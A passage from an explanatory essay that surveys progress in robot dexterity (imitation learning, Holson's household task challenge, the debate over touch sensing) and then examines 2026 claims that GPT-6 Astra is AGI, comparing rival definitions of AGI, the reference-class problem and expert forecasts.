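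No simulation reproduces friction and contact exactly, so a program that has learned in one often fails on a real hand. To deal with this, OpenAI randomly varied the size and weight of the simulated cube, the friction of the fingers and many other features, and widened the range as the program improved. A program that could handle thousands of different simulated cubes had a fair chance of handling a real one.

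The network also had a memory of the attempt so far. In simulation, it turned the cube faster after its first few moves, apparently because it had learned what sort of cube it was holding. When the researchers erased the memory, it slowed down and then sped up again. It had learned to learn, as Jane Wang's network did with the levers.

The network learned only how to turn the faces, while an ordinary program worked out which ones to turn. The system completed about 60 per cent of attempts that needed 15 turns, but only 20 per cent of those that needed 26. People had also chosen the task, the reward and the kinds of variation. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021.

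### Copying a person at the controls

Many companies that teach robots to handle household objects now start with examples instead of trial and error. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a second robot that the first one mimics, and performs a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to imitate the person.

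For each moment of a recording, the network receives the camera images and predicts the person's next movement. This resembles training a language model to predict the next word, because the recording supplies the right answer whatever the network predicts. The robot therefore does not learn by trial and error, though the person controlling it may have.

Holson listed the limits of this method in September 2025. Operators got little sense of how hard the robot was pressing and felt nothing through its fingers. They could rarely control the fingers separately, and he guessed that movements were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot that learns only by copying is unlikely to do better than its operator. Folding towels suits the method because it needs little force and a camera can show whether the robot is holding the cloth.

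Companies reduce the number of examples they need for a new task by starting with a model that is already trained. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and text and produces movements. It learned first from text and images, then from recordings of robots doing many different tasks. The company can then teach it a new task with a few hours of examples. To measure the value of training on robot recordings, Physical Intelligence also tested a model that had learned only from images and text. That model completed none of the new tasks and on average got 9 per cent of the way through them, compared with 72 per cent for the model trained on robot recordings.

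Skills learned on one robot don't transfer easily to another. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University notes that a fixed arm can reach forward without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet. Knowledge of what a shirt looks like may carry over, but the second robot still has to learn to fold it with its own hands. Open X-Embodiment has pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot to find out how much of what one robot learns can help another.

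### Learning from reward on real robots

Once robots have become fairly competent by copying people, they can also learn from their own attempts. In November 2025 Ali Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence described a method that combines examples from people, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from an operator who takes over when an attempt goes wrong.

A second network learns to predict how much longer each attempt will take. Suppose it predicts 30 seconds, and 5 seconds later it predicts 20. The robot is 5 seconds ahead of the forecast, so its recent actions count as good. If the new prediction is 40, the robot is 15 seconds behind, and they count as bad. The main network learns to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and when the robot is working, the system requests only good ones. As in the tic-tac-toe rule, the system learns from the difference between prediction and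 result.

The trained model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failures. This supports the weak form of the thesis but not the strong form, because the robot started with people's examples, just as R1-Zero started with people's text.

### Fifteen household tasks

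Holson was disappointed by a robot competition that featured kickboxing, because people want robots to help with chores. So he proposed 15 tasks in five events, and promised a medal to the first team to do each one. To win, a team had to send an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot doing the task without remote control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took to do it himself. He expected teams to need a year or more to complete the hardest tasks.

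Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing ten of them.

| Event | Physical Intelligence's robots did | They did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing pull door | Round-knob push door (IHMC Robotics did this), self-closing push door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt, turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
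| Tools | Clean a window, make a peanut butter sandwich, use a key | |
| Fingertips | Use a dog-waste bag | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics did this), peel an orange by hand |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter, wash peanut butter off the gripper, wash a greasy pan | |

One of the company's robots did peel an orange, but with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the total as 11, which seems to include the orange. The key result also needs qualifying, because Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. In Holson's task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to turn the right key in the lock without putting the ring down. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson lists a one-handed version as still unclaimed.

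A medal requires only one success, and by the company's own figures its robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. A robot with that success rate would succeed three times in a row only about one time in seven. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Training for the sock task used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards working anywhere seems to take about ten times as much data.

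### The harder set

In January 2026 Holson published 15 more tasks, including catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail flush with the wood, making a bed, sorting a hand of cards and putting on a duvet cover. The time limit for the duvet cover is 46 minutes because Holson himself took so long to do it. Around the start of September, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the tasks.

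The Beijing games in August included two of the same jobs. Robots made hotel beds in an event where judges scored neatness and gave remote-controlled runs half weight, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). This suggests that Holson's bed-making task is within reach. Robots did worse at hammering. Nature Portfolio reports that they had trouble driving nails into a board, even when a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement.

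A person was making the decisions in that failed attempt, so better training of the robot's software would not have helped. The trouble must lie mostly in the robot's hand or in how little the operator could feel through it. Liu says that robot hands have too little contact with a tool to apply much force. The Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in 2024 seem to have had the opposite problem. According to Understanding AI, people were probably controlling them remotely, which would mean that the hardware was good enough for bar work but the software was not.

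### Brooks on learning without touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose company makes wheeled ones for warehouses, thinks most makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that this cannot teach dexterity:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers had already developed ways to record the information that matters to people. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a voice a listener needs.
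2. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Videos of hands therefore leave out information that a robot would need, however many videos there are.

For the third step he describes an experiment in Johansson's laboratory. A woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she couldn't pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and she took about four times as long to light one.

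Brooks adds that robots learn the wrong kind of thing. They learn a policy that picks each action from current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. This is a fair criticism of a policy without memory, but a robot that records the steps it has completed could also follow a plan.

The best evidence against him comes from Holson, who has worked closely with him. Holson chose tasks that he thought would require a sense of force, such as spreading peanut butter. He later learned that Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. Their wrist cameras show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the network can evidently estimate from these images how hard the robot is pressing. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reproduces his admission that he was wrong to think the tasks needed force feedback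 or many-fingered hands.

People can also partly replace touch with sight. Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an illness at 19. He taught himself to walk, eat and write again by watching his own body, but it took constant concentration, and he could collapse if the lights went out.

Brooks can reply that the woman with numbed fingertips also lit her match eventually, but slowly and clumsily, and that Physical Intelligence's robots are slow and unreliable too. This comparison is only suggestive, because robots may be slow for other reasons. The company's examples also came from people operating its robots, so they recorded the robot's own movements as well as pictures and don't show that a robot can learn from videos of human hands. But in December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models became able to transfer skills from human videos to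 robots as the models grew. If independent tests confirm this, it would count more directly against Brooks.

Figure, however, has since shown a robot that uses touch sensors and cameras in its palms, which suggests that it no longer expects ordinary video to be enough. Zaki Hussein, whose company Touchlab develops artificial skin for robots, told Smith that a hand blocks the camera's view at the moment it closes on an object. Robots that rely on cameras have progressed further than Brooks's argument would suggest, but they have yet to match people at jobs that people do largely by feel.

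### Touch sensors and a hand that splits silk

Engineers have begun to record touch in a form that learning systems can use. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* describes a hand from the Chinese company Agilink with a sensor in each fingertip that works rather like a camera pointed at the inside of a soft pad. According to the company, the sensor measures force in three dimensions and detects dents of 0.08 millimetres, which helps to distinguish a slipping object from one that the finger is only brushing. Such sensors turn touch into pictures, which neural networks already handle well, so the second step of Brooks's argument may not hold for long.

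Agilink asked Fu Xianghong, a master of traditional Suzhou embroidery, to train the hand. In the company's video, the hand divides a silk thread into 16 strands, threads a needle, stretches fabric across a frame and stitches. One finger teases the strands apart while the others keep the thread tight. This is far finer work than anything on Holson's lists, but the account comes from the manufacturer, and a video of a success doesn't show how often the hand fails.

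The video also doesn't show what else the hand can do. Brooks told Scientific American this year that when people watch a robot do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has a human's general competence. Someone who can embroider silk can certainly open a snack packet, but we can't infer the same about a robot. Xinrui Bi, who works for AgiBot, the company from which Agilink was spun off, is more cautious than the video. In University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Bi says that robots cannot yet run entirely on their own at scale "because there is not enough data".

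In a 2026 study from Zhejiang University, a robot trained on sight and touch through reinforcement learning and imitation succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at five complex tasks with 25 objects, Báo Hà Tĩnh reports. That is well above Physical Intelligence's 52 per cent, but the tasks were different. To measure what touch adds, researchers have to train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch.

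### Robots at work

Understanding AI gives a first-hand account of a robot from the Chinese company Galbot working in a pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026. The robot took boxes off a shelf and put them into a chute for delivery workers. Each box took about 40 seconds, or about 90 boxes an hour, though Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, whereas a person who has learned to pick up boxes doesn't need a lesson for each new one.

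Galbot has deliberately chosen simple work for its robots. In KrASIA's *Galbot's humanoid robots do the boring stuff, and that's the point*, the company calls training them to hang up clothes "just academic research for now". According to Warehouse Automation's *Humanoid Robots in Warehouses*, UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, has said that its latest humanoids reach only 30 to 50 per cent of human productivity, and only at narrow tasks such as stacking boxes. A customer that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders reports on the Physical Intelligence website that each new model has been faster and more reliable. It also employs a team that steps in remotely when the robots need help.

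Longer jobs are harder because errors accumulate. A robot that completes each step 95 per cent of the time will get through 10 steps without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time, and through 50 steps about 8 per cent of the time, unless it can detect its mistakes and recover. It also has to keep track of what it has done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep a memory of up to 15 minutes by compressing its observations into text, much as GPT-6 Astra kept notes on its games.

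Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should focus on tasks that take five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general-purpose AI models. The newsletter doubts that planning can be separated from carrying out the tasks, because people often change their plan after discovering something during a step. For instance, someone who finds that a sock is still wet has to go back to the dryer.

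### Judging dexterity without a definition

"No one can really define dexterity very well", Rich Walker, the director of Shadow Robot, told Smith. He added that designers have no engineering science of touch for working out which sensors a hand needs for a given object. Walker's company sells hands to researchers, and Nebius, the technology company that produced the article, has an interest in AI for robots, but his view fits the evidence. Physics can specify how hard to squeeze a paper cup, but nobody has a formula for turning a sock inside out, and the people who can do it have only tacit knowledge of how.

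Roboticists therefore measure dexterity by lists of tasks, and each group draws up its own. In The Conversation, Fung suggests asking more generally whether a robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can recover from a mistake without help, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. He wrote that in October 2026 no robot could reliably do the laundry from start to finish.

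Unlike chess, chores have no rules that determine the result, so someone has to decide what counts as finished. For bed-making, Holson requires only that a robot match his own attempt, which he says his wife would not consider very good.

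## Public claims and expert forecasts that machines match human ability

Someone also has to decide what counts as matching human ability as a whole. In September 2026, two people with a stake in that decision announced that a machine had matched it.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people may look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He credited 100,000 of those chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

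TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had said much the same earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. That was in March, when the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. If AGI had already arrived then, Astra's far better score can't be the reason for saying that it has arrived.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, though that doesn't make his claim wrong.

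Brockman seems to know that the terms are loosely defined. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled being struck by Turing's 1950 paper, which sets aside the meaning of intelligence because nobody has defined it well. Turing's idea of teaching a child machine inspired him most, though he did not mention Turing's warning that rewards and punishments can be only part of that teaching.

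### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, but stressed that none is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's game; the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs that people do for pay.

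The evidence for Astra is uneven. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's game. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Both scores are well below its scores in mathematics, though a score below 100 per cent doesn't show that people would do better. TNW reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. The society also warns against crediting one system with what another did. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

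Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are within reach of many people, such as following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of a new video game in a few hours, or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Others are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* commits Marcus to give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems succeed, and Brundage to give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if they fail. Brundage must have been very confident, since he would break even only if he won ten times out of eleven.

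The AGI Society says that Marcus and Brundage regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality. But someone who can't produce prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries can do at most seven of the tasks, so almost every human being would fail. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. None of the ten requires hands, because the bet left out working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which was on a list Marcus published in 2022.

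### Five definitions and one system

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict text, so mastering language leads to everything else. He accepts that this isn't true of people, who can lose language and still do arithmetic.

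OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages or hours. Suppose that desk work earns 60 per cent of a country's wages but takes up only 45 per cent of its working hours. A system that beat people at nine-tenths of desk work and could do nothing else would cover 54 per cent of the wages but only about 40 per cent of the hours, so it would meet the definition by wages but not by hours. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

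Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". His definition covers more cognitive tasks than OpenAI's but no physical work.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They list ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and give each a weight of 10 per cent. By their count GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57, with nothing for storing long-term memories. Equal weights mean that a system with no such memory could still score 90 per cent. The amnesic patient H.M. had a similar gap, and he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. (Marcus is one of the many co-authors, as Forrester points out.)

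*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, gives the most detailed scheme. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, is one of six kinds of learning in the scheme, alongside observation, practice and language learning. The scheme specifies only what a system should be able to do, so it isn't evidence about how people came to have these abilities.

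The table compares the five definitions.

| Definition | Language | Logical thought | Manual skill | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks | The source of generality | No fixed level required | Not required | Yes, and so were models in 2023 |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Counts where people are paid for it | Counts where people are paid for it | Counts, but a system might qualify without it | Not shown |
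| Hassabis: any cognitive task | Required | Required | Left out, unless it is cognitive | No, since he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten weighted abilities | Mainly reading and writing | Reasoning and mathematics, each 10 per cent | Left out | Not if it can't store lasting memories |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Split between perception, generation and learning | A faculty of its own | One entry under generation | Undecided until people take the same tests |

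Even Burnell and colleagues, who do mention motor control, leave touch out of the detailed list because its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of abilities or on efficiency at learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim sounds strong because it pairs an easy requirement, "many tasks", with a demanding label, "well-educated adult". Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring,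 so other people might score them differently.

Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about machines can't be expected to end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things. This is true of systems that meet some definitions and fail others, but there would be much less to argue about if a machine could do any job, learn new ones as fast as a person, and cook.

Financial interests further complicate claims of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that leaked documents showed Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in their contract as a system that generates $100 billion in profit. A product could meet this definition without being general. An announcement of AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work, so the two companies had opposing interests in when it came.

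### Which people, which tasks, what resources

Two sceptics about Astra judged it against very different people. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Fletcher and Khan point out that the companies' definitions don't specify whether the comparison is with the best human at each task, an average one, one picked at random or humanity as a whole.

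This is the *reference-class problem*. "Human-level" means nothing definite until someone says which people, which tasks and what resources.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would give each system a percentile on each of ten faculties, and describe one that scores above the median on all ten as matching the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. This test is much harder than it sounds. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores on mental tests are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in eleven would pass. A system could therefore fail this test and still be more capable overall than most people.

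The choice of tasks matters as much. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The effect depends on the kind of change. If 1 per cent of the tasks are replaced with ones the system always fails, its average score falls by at most one percentage point, which matters only if the system is near the pass mark. But if every task changes slightly, for example because all the questions are reworded, the average could collapse.

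Majumdar also proves, with an argument related to the halting problem, that no program can decide for every possible system whether it is AGI. Researchers can still test a particular system on a large sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

Resources include time, money and tools. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A model that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search, not that it remembers the date. They propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools, which partly addresses the problem.

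Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace the single "human average" with a scale based on everyone alive. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level of difficulty is:

level = −log(p), to a base B

With a base of 10, each step up the scale means that one-tenth as many people succeed. Each of the 18 scales, which cover different kinds of ability and knowledge, needs its own base. Otherwise, level 3 could mean one person in 1,000 for reasoning and one in 27 for knowledge, if the true bases were 10 and 3. The human results come from school tests, such as the international PISA and TIMSS surveys, and from reasoning tests that adults have taken. With the bases adjusted, current models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

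Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate how everyone would do, given the results of those who took the test and a description of who they were. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. But they can't check the estimate for all of humanity in this way. The method also uses a language model to help set the human standard by which language models are judged.

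A difficulty they don't have to face, because their questions are all text, is what the scale would do with ordinary abilities:

| Task | Share of people who succeed | Level, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a full cup | About 99% | 0.0 |
| A question that half of people get right | 50% | 0.3 |
| Wason's card puzzle, at the rate in his early experiments | 4% | 1.4 |
| A problem that one person in 1,000 can solve | 0.1% | 3.0 |

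Holding a conversation would also be near zero. The scale ranks tasks by how few people can do them, so its lowest level contains nearly every ability people share, including most of those that are still hard for robots.

### Is human intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the assumption behind all these comparisons, that human ability is a good model of generality. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

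Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis compares the brain to Turing's universal machine, which could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

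They are right about the fraction. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for answering yes or no based on those facts. That number has 309 digits, and no brain could tell all the rules apart. But nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, and no machine could master them all either. So the argument shows that people aren't universal, which Hassabis had not claimed. He can still call people general in the everyday sense, just as a general hospital is general though it can't treat every disease.

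Goldfeder and colleagues would aim instead for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and also do important things that humans can't, though someone still has to decide what is important. They think the speed of learning a new task is easier to measure than performance at every task, which is close to Chollet's view. They also expect such a system to learn mostly by predicting missing parts of its data and building a model of the world, so they give trial and error a smaller role than Silver and Sutton do.

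They criticise Hassabis's definition for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical ability can be separated at all. In 2021 she listed the idea that intelligence is all in the brain among four fallacies of AI research, citing evidence that human concepts draw on the systems people use to perceive and move. This view is hard to reconcile with mathematics, where models without bodies now solve research problems. Nor does a person who loses the use of their hands necessarily think less well. Her doubt is more convincing for everyday tasks. Dealing with a sock that is still wet takes touch, understanding and a change of plan, and it isn't clear which of these a test of "cognitive tasks" should include.

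### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters have different events in mind.

| Forecaster | Event | Manual work included? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | No, on his definition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
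| The institute's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions | The same | No | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

The institute's 2050 forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and its panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. If AGI does arrive by then, there is an even chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. (The calculation is rough, because medians taken across many people don't combine exactly.) A reader who saw only "2050" would think the experts more confident than they are. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

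Aguilera Briones cites the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers as the usual source for expert opinion. The survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so it seems that machines able to do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' two forecasts were 69 years apart, and both are unlikely to be right. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do. The forecasts depend so much on the wording of the question that a single date deserves little weight.

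In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, but by May 2026 he said it would arrive around 2030 or sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He knows more than most people about what is under development, but his company also sells it, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI seriously.

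His account of what is missing may be more useful than his dates. In an interview in April, he said that models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and reason inconsistently. The first two are failures to retain what was learned by trial and error. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when it could keep its reasoning between moves, which suggests that he was right to stress memory. But Astra carried nothing over from one game to the next, so the results don't show that the problem is solved.

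A forecast is evidence of what informed people expect, and it is stronger evidence when they define the event and have a record that others can check. Only a test can show that a machine has an ability, and a long list of bad forecasts doesn't show that machines will fail. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year as "mostly false", but the sceptics Landgrebe and Smith were also too confident about what machines would not do.

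Researchers have been especially wrong about manual skill and mathematics. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, the median researcher expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050. By October 2026, language models were solving research-level mathematics problems, but no robot could reliably do the laundry.
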